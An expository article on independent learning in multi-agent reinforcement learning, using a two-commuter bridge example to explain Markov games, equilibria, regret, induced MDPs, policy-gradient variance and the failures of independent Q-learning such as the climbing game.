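# Independent learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why local information and decentralised updates scale to many players

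## Markov games and the information each player has

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error while other programs learn in the same environment. Its applications include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, automated trading and video games. Independent learning is the simplest approach. Each learner, or player, runs its own learning algorithm using only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other players as part of the environment, as a driver treats traffic. This approach scales to many players because each learner compares only its own actions, whereas a planner who decides for everyone must compare combinations of actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players.

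Even if each update takes little computation, the players may not converge in a reasonable time, and if they do converge, the outcome may be bad for all of them. The terms for distinguishing these issues come partly from reinforcement learning and partly from game theory.

### One learner

Work on a single learner usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the learner sees a state s and picks an action a. It receives a numerical reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know R or T in advance and has to find out by acting.

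Suppose Ruth drives to work each morning either over a bridge or along a river road. The state is whether the bridge is open or under repair. The bridge route takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 50 during repairs, while the river road always takes 30. Ruth's reward is minus her travel time in minutes. Traffic wears the bridge, so each time she crosses it when it is open, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be under repair the next morning. Repairs last one day.

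A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from state s onwards, with a reward t days ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; setting it below 1 keeps an endless sum finite. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, each day, that the whole process stops. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum if the learner takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

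Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

Let γ be 0.9, and let Ruth's policy be to cross when the bridge is open and take the river road during repairs. On a morning when the bridge is open, the Q-value of crossing is about −208 and that of the river road is about −217. Crossing saves ten minutes today but adds a little under one minute of expected later delay. A learner that has these two Q-values can choose the action with the larger one without needing a model of the bridge.

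### Several learners

Suppose a second driver, Omar, has the same choice. If both take the bridge, they slow each other down and each trip takes 40 minutes. The chance of repairs also doubles to 20 percent. Ruth's reward and tomorrow's state now depend on Omar's decision as well as her own.

The standard model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a set of N players, a set of states, a transition function, and, for each player, a set of actions and a reward function. All players act at once, and their actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). Player i receives the reward R_i(s, a), and the next state follows T(s′ | s, a), so both depend on every player's action. The model reduces to an MDP when there is one player and to a repeated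 one-shot game when there is one state.

Ruth's best policy now depends on Omar's and his on hers, so we need another standard in place of "optimal". Game theory has several. They are easiest to see on a single morning with the bridge open, ignoring wear. The trip takes 20 minutes for someone alone on the bridge, 40 minutes if both use it, and 30 minutes by the river.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of separately randomised policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Let U_i(π) be player i's expected return when the players follow π, and let π₋ᵢ be everyone else's policies. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if U_i(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ U_i(π) for every player i and every alternative π′ᵢ. "Ruth crosses, Omar takes the river" is an equilibrium because switching alone would take Ruth from 20 minutes to 30, or Omar from 30 to 40. The reverse is also an equilibrium. In a third, each tosses a private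 coin and both average 30 minutes. The definition gives no basis for selecting one of the three, though Ruth and Omar would have preferences among them.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Learning algorithms that run for a finite time can usually guarantee only this, and the players' rewards may be far below those in a Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player a reward of 100. In another outcome of the same game, each player receives 1 and can gain at most 1 by changing only its own strategy. That outcome is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1, and it would remain one if the 100 were raised to a million.

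A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint policy, which may coordinate the players' choices, from which no player gains by committing in advance to a policy of their own. Suppose a radio station tosses a coin each morning and announces who gets the bridge. Ruth and Omar each average 25 minutes, which is faster than either manages with private coins. If Ruth ignores the announcement and always takes the bridge, she meets Omar there half the time and averages 30 minutes. She also averages 30 if she always takes the river road. The same is true for Omar, so following the announcement is a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but this CCE is not a Nash equilibrium, because the two drivers' choices are correlated.

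Regret applies to a history of play instead of a single joint policy, and measures how much better a player would have done with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Suppose that over ten mornings Ruth crossed five times, four of them together with Omar, and took the river road five times. She drove for 330 minutes in total. Omar crossed on seven of the ten mornings, so Ruth would have driven 7 × 40 + 3 × 20 = 340 minutes if she had always crossed, and 300 if she had always taken the river road. Her regret is 30 minutes, or 3 per morning. A player has "no regret" if average regret goes to zero or below as the history grows.

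The calculation holds Omar's choices fixed, although if Omar were learning, he would have reacted if Ruth had never crossed. Low regret also does not necessarily mean high reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Albrecht and colleagues note that the only joint policy without regret in this game is for both to defect every time. Theorists also use a stricter measure called Nash regret. At each iteration of learning, they take the largest gain that any player could get by deviating from the current policies, and they average these gains over the iterations.

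Regret matters for independent learning because a player can keep its own regret low without coordinating with anyone. In repeated one-shot games, if every player keeps its regret low, the record of their joint play approaches the set of CCEs. Separate learners can therefore produce coordinated play. Suppose Ruth and Omar drift into alternating, with the bridge hers on even days and his on odd days. Over many days, their record matches the radio station's, although neither of them consults a coin.

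*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) explains that this link does not hold in Markov games. If Ruth had followed a different policy, that would have changed how often the bridge was under repair, and so the situations in which she and Omar met. How often each situation would have come up also depends on Omar's policies, which keep changing and which Ruth cannot see.

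### Who knows what

In the usual definition of a Markov game, every player sees the full state and everyone's past actions. Learning methods differ in how much of this information they use, and some also use information beyond it.

The most centralised case is a single learner that chooses every player's action. For the commuters, this would be a dispatcher who sees every road, assigns every car a route each morning and learns from everybody's travel times. The dispatcher faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are joint actions. It needs to communicate with every car, and it needs one number to maximise, such as the sum of all drivers' rewards, which here is minus the total travel time. The obvious choice is the shared reward when all players have the same one, but when their rewards differ, there may be no way of combining them that leads to an equilibrium.

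Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses the dispatcher only during training. In a simulator, the training program might use the positions and routes of all cars to judge whether Ruth's choice was good. After training, her policy uses only what she can see. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls CTDE methods perhaps the most common kind. They do not help players who must learn on the road and cannot coordinate beforehand.

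Learners can also exchange messages with their neighbours instead of relying on a centre. Ruth might text the people on her street how long her trip over the bridge took. In the formal model, a message is an action that other players can observe but that does not change the state. The modeller can limit how far messages travel or let some get lost. The players determine what their messages reveal, and players that start without a common code have to learn one.

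Some learners receive no messages but see what the other players do. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Ruth counts how often Omar has crossed, treats that frequency as his policy, and picks her best reply to it. She can do this without knowing how much Omar minds a slow journey, but in the basic version she must know how her own travel time depends on both choices. Fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoffs, but Shapley found a game in which it does not converge.

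An independent learner uses none of this. Ruth knows that she crossed and that it took 40 minutes. Her update does not take into account whether Omar, an accident or the weather delayed her. Yorulmaz and colleagues specify that players do not observe one another's policies, losses, value functions or random bits, and that they neither share randomness nor communicate while they learn. The ban on shared randomness rules out the radio station. It also makes a coordinated record of play hard to reuse, because Ruth and Omar would have to draw the same past day from it and each repeat their part. Some algorithms let players learn separately but rely on such a common draw when the players act.

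*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) uses the word "independent" less strictly. It calls learners independent if they do not coordinate with their opponent, even if they observe the opponent's actions. Only its "minimal information" setting, where a player may not even know that an opponent exists, matches the strict sense.

Economists call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's updates do not use the other players' payoffs, and radically uncoupled if they do not use the other players' actions either. Independent learning is radically uncoupled, while fictitious play is only uncoupled. Foster and Young (2006) introduced radical uncoupling in *Regret testing: Learning to play Nash equilibrium without knowing you have an opponent*.

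Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Radically uncoupled rules use even less information, yet Foster and Young constructed some whose play comes arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium behaviour in any finite two-person game. Germano and Lugosi modified the idea so that play converges in finite games generally.

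The results are compatible because the successful rules use things that the impossibility proof leaves out. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players experiment at random and have some memory. Where an equilibrium without randomisation exists, remembering the last two periods is enough to reach it. In effect, the players search at random until they have no reason to change their actions. This result establishes what is possible in the long run when the same one-shot game repeats, but we learn little from it about how long the search takes, and even less about games with a changing state.

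### Two meanings of local information

"Local information" can mean two different things. In most theorems, each player sees the state, which all players share, and its own actions and rewards, but not the other players' actions. For example, Ruth and Omar might both read on a public notice every morning whether the bridge is open, while neither sees which way the other goes. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to robot soccer, where a robot may see the whole field but receive no data on the other robots' actions, and to a market where prices are public but trades are private.

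In most work with neural networks, each player receives its own observation, such as a camera image or the part of a map around it, instead of the state. Ruth sees the queue in front of her windscreen. A short queue might mean that the morning is quiet, or that the bridge has closed and the other drivers already know.

When a player sees only part of the state, earlier observations could settle what the latest one leaves unclear, so the player's policy should depend on its history of observations and actions. Amato warns that a policy based on a single observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. In practice, designers often use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the history from one step to the next. More is hidden from each player than from a lone learner, because the hidden information includes what the other players have seen and will act on.

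A convergence theorem for players who share a state does not cover cars that each steer using only their own cameras. If the shared state lists every car's position, the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of cars, even when each player considers only its own actions.

### Tan's hunters

The comparison between independent and better-informed learners goes back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), a conference paper that examined whether cooperating learners outperform the same number of independent ones, and what drawbacks cooperation has. The players were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each saw only the nearest prey within a limited field of view, so their information was local in the narrower sense. They learned by Q-learning, which revises a table of Q-values after every step.

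When one hunter could catch a prey alone, independent hunters eventually did as well as hunters that pooled their experience or updated a single common policy (a forerunner of today's parameter sharing), but they learned more slowly. Hunters with a wide field of view benefited from telling each other what they saw, but these reports interfered with training for the most short-sighted hunters.

The results changed when a catch required two hunters. Independent hunters each learned to head straight for the nearest prey. They succeeded only when they happened to choose the same one, and their performance kept fluctuating. Tan attributed this to the hunters ignoring each other, since a hunter could not tell whether its partner was close by or far away. Tan then let each hunter see its partner's position too. These hunters started more slowly because they had many more situations to learn about,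 but they overtook the independent ones and ended well ahead. This happened even with a single prey on the grid, when the hunters could not chase different targets, apparently because those that saw their partners had learned better ways to close in from two sides.

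## Why a player's own data is enough to update its policy

As long as the other players keep their policies fixed, their choices are part of the environment's randomness, so each player faces an ordinary MDP. A player can therefore use any single-agent learning method, which needs only that player's own states, actions and rewards.

### Averaging out the other players

Suppose that Omar crosses with probability 1/4 whenever the bridge is open, and takes the river road during repairs. If Ruth crosses, her trip takes 20 minutes when Omar doesn't cross and 40 when he does, which averages 25. The chance of repairs the next day is 10 percent if she crosses alone and 20 percent if Omar crosses too, which averages 12.5 percent. If she takes the river road, she drives for 30 minutes, and the chance of repairs is 2.5 percent because Omar may still cross and wear out the bridge. Ruth can plan using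 these averages without considering Omar separately.

The same averaging works for any number of players. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everyone except player i, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose them in state s. Player i then faces these average rewards and transition probabilities:

r̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R_i(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

T̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

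Both sums run over all combinations a₋ᵢ. Yorulmaz and colleagues call the result the player's induced MDP. Each of the player's policies has the same value there as in the original game, so the best policy in the induced MDP is a best reply to the others' current policies.

The Q-value of an action in this process is the averaged Q-value. Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, define it as

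Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ),

where Q_i(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) is player i's expected discounted return after the whole joint action. Let Ruth keep the discount factor and the policy that she had when she drove alone. On an open morning, her averaged Q-value is about −255 for crossing and −260 for the river road. Crossing saves her five minutes today and adds about 0.4 minutes of expected later delay.

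The averaging relies on two conditions besides fixed policies. First, the others' choices must depend only on the current state. If Omar avoided the bridge on the day after a jam, yesterday's traffic would help Ruth predict today's, and "the bridge is open" would no longer be a sufficient description of her situation. Second, given the state, their choices must be independent of hers. When both drivers follow the radio station's coin, Ruth always finds the bridge empty when she crosses. She would conclude from her record that crossing takes 20 minutes, but it would take her 40 on one of Omar's days.

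A player that sees only part of the state is in a weaker position. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies games in which each player has its own state and the others affect it only through their distribution over states. When the others' policies are fixed, a player generally faces a partially observed MDP, in which its latest observation is not enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The process becomes an ordinary MDP if the player sees the distribution and all the others use the same policy. If their policies differ, what happens next also depends on which player is in which state, which the distribution does not show.

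### What the player's own record contains

Ruth does not need to know Omar's probability of crossing. If she crosses on 40 open mornings, about 30 of her trips will take 20 minutes and about 10 will take 40, so her mean travel time will be close to 25. Repairs will follow about one crossing in eight. The other players choose actions at the frequencies set by their policies, so a plain average over Ruth's record estimates the sums in the formulas above. With 50 other drivers, there would be 2^50 combinations of their choices, but Ruth would still only need to average her own travel times. The number of mornings she needs depends on how much those times vary.

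Long trips and repairs tend to occur together in her record, because both are more likely when Omar crosses. This correlation does not bias her estimate, since the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated. It would matter to a driver who wanted to avoid a very bad week.

Yorulmaz and colleagues turn this into an estimator for games played in episodes of H steps. All players keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes. Each time a player chooses action a_i in state s, it adds up its own costs from there to the end of the episode, and it averages these totals over all such visits. To get enough visits, every player tries each of its actions with at least some minimum probability. The proof also assumes that each state comes up in an episode with probability at least κ. The required block length is proportional to the number of actions of one player,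 divided by κ and by the share of play reserved for exploration. It grows only logarithmically with the number of players and does not depend on the number of joint actions. A block of this length is enough for one accurate update, but the players may need a great many updates.

### From values to a policy update

Some methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that increases the player's value fastest. This direction is the policy gradient, and Alatur and colleagues give it as

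∂V_i / ∂π_i(a_i | s) = (1/(1−γ)) · d(s) · Q̄_i(s, a_i).

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time the players spend in state s, or (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s). It appears because a policy change matters more in a state that comes up often. If Ruth starts on an open morning, d is about 0.90 for "open" and 0.10 for "under repair". Her probabilities must sum to one, so only the difference between the two averaged Q-values matters. If she moved one percentage point of probability from the bridge to the river road, she would lose about 0.01 × 10 × 0.90 × 4.6, or 0.41 discounted minutes.

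The other players influence both d(s) and Q̄_i, but the player can estimate the product of the two without knowing how. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, the player waits until an episode ends and then multiplies its total reward by the sum of ∇ log π_i(a_t | s_t) over the episode's steps, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to its own policy's parameters. Updating the parameters in the resulting direction makes the actions in a high-reward episode more likely.

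The probability of a whole episode is the product of the environment's transition probabilities, the player's own action probabilities and everyone else's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the terms for the player's own actions depend on its parameters. The other terms have a derivative of zero, so the player doesn't need to know them. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, for both players in a two-player Markov game. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves the same for any number of players. That paper's bound on the variance is inversely proportional to the probability of the player's least likely action, so a driver who almost never takes the river road may get a very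 noisy estimate of whether she should.

Even if every player has the correct gradient, the players may not make progress together. Each gradient is the best direction for one player if the others' policies stay fixed, but the others are updating too. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) explains that the players' combined steps do not, in general, climb any single function. The players can cycle, or settle at a point where one of them would still gain by deviating.

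### Memory, computation and communication

With ten players and ten actions each, a table with one entry for every joint action has 10^10 entries per state, which takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Ten separate tables of averaged Q-values have 100 entries per state in total, or 400 bytes. An eleventh player would make the joint table ten times larger, but would add only one more separate table, with ten entries per state.

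The same ratio applies to computation, since using an unstructured joint table means comparing ten billion numbers, while each independent player compares ten. Filling the joint table also takes at least ten billion visits to each state, because every joint action must occur at least once.

A joint learner must also collect the actions of all ten players at every step, whereas independent players send nothing. Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that limited bandwidth, delays or privacy constraints can make this collection difficult or impossible in large systems.

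These figures overstate the advantage when the game has a simple structure. If Ruth's travel time depends only on how many of the 50 other drivers are on the bridge, she can store 51 numbers, one for each possible count, instead of 2^50. A neural network can also represent a function of the joint action without listing every combination.

The smaller table also contains less information. Ruth cannot tell from her average of 25 minutes that the trip takes 20 minutes alone and 40 in company. If Omar started crossing on three open mornings out of four, a driver who had stored both numbers and counted his crossings could work out the new average, 35 minutes, as soon as she noticed the change. Ruth would have to wait until enough slow trips had raised her average.

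### Estimates go out of date

Suppose Ruth and Omar each cross the bridge on a quarter of open mornings. Both find that the bridge takes 25 minutes on average and the river road 30, so both decide to cross every time, and the bridge now takes 40 minutes. Each had a correct estimate, which became wrong when the other started crossing every time.

With many players, small changes can add up to a large one. If 100 other drivers each have a 1 percent chance of changing their choice, the chance that at least one of them acts differently on a given morning is 63 percent. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a limit on how far a player's averaged Q-values can move between successive updates when everyone uses their algorithm. The limit is proportional to the number of players, the size of their learning steps and the cube of the episode length. If the number of players doubles, they have to halve their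 steps to keep the same guarantee. This limit is for the worst case, and the values move much less in games where the players hardly affect one another.

All players keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes so that their estimates stay valid. They don't need to exchange messages to do this, but they need a shared schedule. If Omar changed his policy in the middle of Ruth's block, her estimates would average over his old and new policies.

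### A shared state can grow with the number of players

The 100 entries in the comparison above are for a single state. If the state lists the positions of ten cars, each on one of 100 stretches of road, there are 100^10, or 10^20, states, so an independent player with ten actions needs a table of 10^21 entries. Independent learning reduces the factor for actions from 10^10 to 10 but leaves the factor for states unchanged.

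The amount of data needed also grows with the number of states. At any step, the probabilities of all possible states add up to one, so the least likely state has a probability of at most one divided by the number of states. If all the positions are possible at the same step, the κ in Yorulmaz and colleagues' block length is therefore at most 10^−20, and the block would have to be longer than any experiment.

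Designers can keep each car's table or network small by giving it only the car's own surroundings as input. The car's estimates then also average over everything it cannot see, and the probability of each hidden situation depends on how all the cars have been driving, including the one that is learning. The estimates may still converge. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that if all players keep their policies fixed, the values a player learns by treating its observations as states converge under mild conditions, even when it observes only its own local state. They call the limits "subjective" values because they are the values of an MDP that may not be the player's actual environment.

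### One player's effect on a team reward

So far Ruth has learned from her own travel time. In cooperative problems, all players often receive the same reward, such as minus their total travel time. Ruth's record is still enough in principle, because the average over many mornings is correct, but she may need far more mornings.

Suppose that Ruth's choice of route changes her own trip by five minutes, and that each driver's time varies independently with a standard deviation of ten minutes. If she tries each route on 32 mornings, the five-minute difference is twice the standard error of her comparison. If she sees only the total time for 100 drivers, she needs 3,200 mornings on each route for the same precision. The variances of independent terms add, so the total has 100 times the variance of one driver's time, while her choice still changes it by only five minutes. Using the average instead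 of the total does not help, because it divides both her effect and the standard deviation by 100.

The variance of a gradient estimate can be misleading on its own. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple cooperative game with two actions per player in which this variance falls as players join. But the expected gradient falls faster, and the probability that an estimate from one sample points in a helpful direction decreases exponentially with the number of players. The paper acknowledges that the example is artificial. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion. Under its assumptions, a team reward carries less information about one player's action as the team grows, so several small teams may learn better than one large one.

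Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the variance of a player's gradient estimate in a one-step game where N players each assign a unit of demand to one of N resources and all receive the same penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with five players to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many players. This is somewhat steeper than the proportional growth expected from the argument about independent terms.

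Information about the other players does not remove this noise by itself. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a gradient estimate that uses the Q-value of the joint action with one that uses the averaged Q-value. The joint estimate has extra variance because its Q-value fluctuates with everyone's actions, and the bound on this extra variance grows in proportion to the number of other players. The comparison assumes that both Q-values are known exactly. An independent player has to estimate its averaged Q-values from sampled returns, which contain the same fluctuations.

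A learner that sees everyone's actions can cancel much of the noise by subtracting the return it would expect given what the others actually did, averaged over its own possible actions. Kuba and colleagues show that the bound on the extra variance then no longer depends on the number of players. Independent players cannot compute this expected return because they do not know what the others did.

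In practice, centralised training does not always help either. Yang and Liu also compared three methods on a cloud-computing task in which N dispatchers send jobs to N servers and share one reward. The methods were their own, independent PPO, in which each player trains a neural network by a widely used policy-gradient method, and a CTDE version of PPO. With two players, all three performed about equally well. With ten, independent PPO scored −28.7, the CTDE version −29.4, and their method −9.7. Their method uses guidance from an engineering model of how the load should be spread over the servers, which the other two did not have, so lower noise may not be the only reason for the gap.

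### Bagnell and Ng on local and global rewards

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many trials a team needs if it learns only from a global reward. They constructed a game with one state and one step. Each of n players has two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, and the learner sees only the average of these rewards. To come within 0.05 of the best average, any learning algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

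(0.32n − 1.39) / log(n + 1)

trials, which is roughly linear in n.

The proof counts the possible outcomes. Each trial yields one of n + 1 averages, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. An algorithm that does not randomise turns each record into one final policy, so it can reach at most (n + 1)^m policies. If a coin toss decides which action is right for each player, any particular policy will be right for about half the players, and the probability that it is right for at least 90 percent of them is at most e^(−0.32n). If m is too small, probably none of the policies the algorithm can reach will meet that 90 percent threshold, so the algorithm must fail on at least one assignment of right actions. A further step extends the argument to algorithms that randomise.

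For example, Bagnell and Ng suggest that 100,000 traffic lights learning from one citywide figure a day may need on the order of 100,000 days. That estimate leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the minimum is about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

The rewards in this game contain no noise. Learning is difficult because a single number per trial carries too little information about which actions are right for n players, even when a central learner chooses every action. A central learner could solve the game in n + 1 trials by changing one player's action at a time and observing the average reward, so the bound is not far from the best possible. If players see their own rewards, one trial is enough, because a reward of 0 means that the player's other action is right.

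Bagnell and Ng also proved that, in games with many states and steps, the number of trials a learner needs grows only as log n if it sees every player's local reward. The result requires that each player's next state depend only on its own action and the states of a limited number of neighbours, and that the learner know who these neighbours are. The learner also needs a way of exploring that produces every local situation often enough. It explores, estimates a small table of transitions and rewards for each player, and then uses these tables to compute a good joint policy.

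The logarithm arises because every trial provides data for all n tables at once. More players mean more tables that could be wrong, but the probability of a serious error in each table falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials make up for many more tables. Errors also stay local, because within one trial a player can affect only the players it can reach through a chain of neighbours.

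This learner pools everyone's data and solves one large model, so it is not independent. Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that the computation remains heavy. Their theorem shows that local rewards can reduce the amount of data needed, but it does not show that separate learners will find a good joint policy.

One of their experiments comes closer to independent learning. In a network of computers arranged in a ring, a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed, and the players must decide which machines to reboot. Players that ran REINFORCE on rewards from their own neighbourhood needed about the same number of examples at every network size tested, up to more than 100 machines. With the global reward, the examples needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of machines. The local version is not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy, because each player ignores its effects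 on machines further away.

Ruth's travel time has the same limitation. Suppose Omar crosses on two out of five open mornings, ignoring wear on the bridge. Crossing takes Ruth 28 minutes on average, two fewer than the river road, but it delays Omar by 20 minutes whenever he also crosses, or eight minutes on average. If Ruth learns from her own travel time, she will cross, and their combined travel time will rise by six minutes on average.

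## Independent Q-learning, its failures and their remedies

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods a player can run on its own record. The player keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. The table converges to the values of a best reply if the other players' policies are fixed, but it may never converge if they are learning too. Players who share a reward also often settle on an outcome worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

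### One step of the update

In state s, player i takes action a_i, receives the reward r and sees the next state s′. It then changes one entry:

Q_i(s, a_i) ← Q_i(s, a_i) + α [r + γ max Q_i(s′, u) − Q_i(s, a_i)],

where the maximum runs over the player's own actions u. The sum r + γ max Q_i(s′, u) is the target. It combines the reward that the player has just received with the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the way that the entry moves towards the target.

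Suppose Ruth has so far had the road to herself. For mornings when the bridge is open, her table contains −208 for crossing and −217 for the river road. Today she crosses, meets Omar and takes 40 minutes, and the next morning the bridge is open again. Her target is −40 + 0.9 × (−208), or about −227. With α = 0.1, the entry for crossing falls from −208 to about −210. The entry for the river road does not change, and nothing in the calculation refers to Omar.

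Ruth must also try the river road occasionally, or its entry will never improve. Under the ε-greedy rule, she picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest Q-value. Under Boltzmann exploration, she picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). A high "temperature" τ makes her choices nearly random, and designers usually lower it over time.

### Why the single-player proof fails

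A single learner in an MDP converges to the correct Q-values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The rates must sum to infinity, so that the learner can overcome any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

The proof treats each update as a noisy step towards a new table FQ. With the average rewards and transition probabilities of the player's induced MDP, this table is

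(FQ)(s, a_i) = r̄_i(s, a_i) + γ Σ T̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) max Q(s′, u).

Applying F to two tables multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Therefore, F leaves exactly one table unchanged, and the learner's table approaches it.

If Omar changes his policy, r̄ and T̄ change, so F changes too. Ruth's correct entry for crossing is −208 if he never crosses and −255 if he crosses on a quarter of open mornings. Her correct entries therefore change while she is still learning them, and changes in her policy alter Omar's correct entries in turn.

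Shrinking learning rates can make this worse. Suppose Ruth counts only today's travel time and uses the rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which give a plain average. She has crossed 100 times, at an average of 25 minutes, when Omar starts to cross every morning. She needs more than 50 further trips of 40 minutes before her average rises above the 30 minutes that the river road takes. With a constant rate of 0.1 she would need only four, but her table would never settle, because every unusually fast or slow trip would move her estimate a tenth of the way towards that trip's time.

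According to Amato, it is an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and what it converges to. In simple games it often converges. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, let two players choose repeatedly between two actions, with a reward of 10 for each if they matched and 0 otherwise. With purely random exploration, both actions are worth 5 on average, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, the players quickly coordinated, settling on each action in about half the runs. Once one player happened to favour an action slightly, that action became better for the other.

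Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem for repeated one-shot games with a common reward: if learning rates shrink as above, and exploration falls to zero slowly enough that the players still try every action infinitely often, the probability that they are at an equilibrium approaches one. Their argument is informal, and Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, call Claus and Boutilier's claims conjectures.

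### The climbing game

Even if the players reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one. The standard example is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, in which two players each choose a, b or c and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row player: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row player: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

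The highest payoff is 11, when both players choose a. At first, however, both explore almost at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate that the row player then earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c, while the column player earns −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both therefore start to favour c.

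In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the players then moved from c to b in two steps. While the column player chose c, the row player earned 6 from b and only 5 from c, so it switched to b. The column player could then earn 7 from b instead of 6 from c, so it switched too. They stayed there because neither player gains by changing alone when both play b. If the column player chooses only between a and b, a is the row player's best action only when the column player chooses a more than 73 percent of the time.

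This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Players prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average when the other players choose arbitrarily. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example without any penalties. Two players earn 10 if both choose a, nothing if only one does, and between 5 and 7 for every combination of b and c. Against a random partner, a earns 3.3 on average, b 3.7 and c 4.3, so the players tend towards c, which earns them 7 if both choose it. Wei and Luke note that the problem can arise only if each player has at least three actions.

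Independent Q-learners found the best outcome of the climbing game in 16 percent of runs in Matignon and colleagues' experiments and 17 percent in Wei and Luke's, after both groups had tuned the exploration settings. These settings can greatly affect the results. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, there are two equally good outcomes and a penalty if the players aim for different ones. Matignon and colleagues' Q-learners reached one of the good outcomes in 97 percent of runs when the exploration temperature fell by 0.3 percent per round, in 62 percent when it fell by 1 percent, and in none when it fell by 10 percent.

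Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested players that stored a separate value for each joint action. These players weighted the values by how often the partner had chosen each action, and used the resulting averages to choose their own. The averages were roughly the same as those of the independent learners, and the players did only slightly better.

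### Exploration by many players

Players can also find the best outcome and lose it again. Suppose that both play a in the climbing game, the row player's table has 11 for a and 5 for c, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the column player explores b twice in a row, the row player's entry for a falls to 6.9 and then to 3.2. The row player now prefers c, although the column player was only exploring.

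As Matignon and colleagues point out, this gets harder to avoid as the number of players grows. If each of n players explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.05, this is 10 percent with two players, 40 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Players can explore less often, but then each takes longer to try its own actions.

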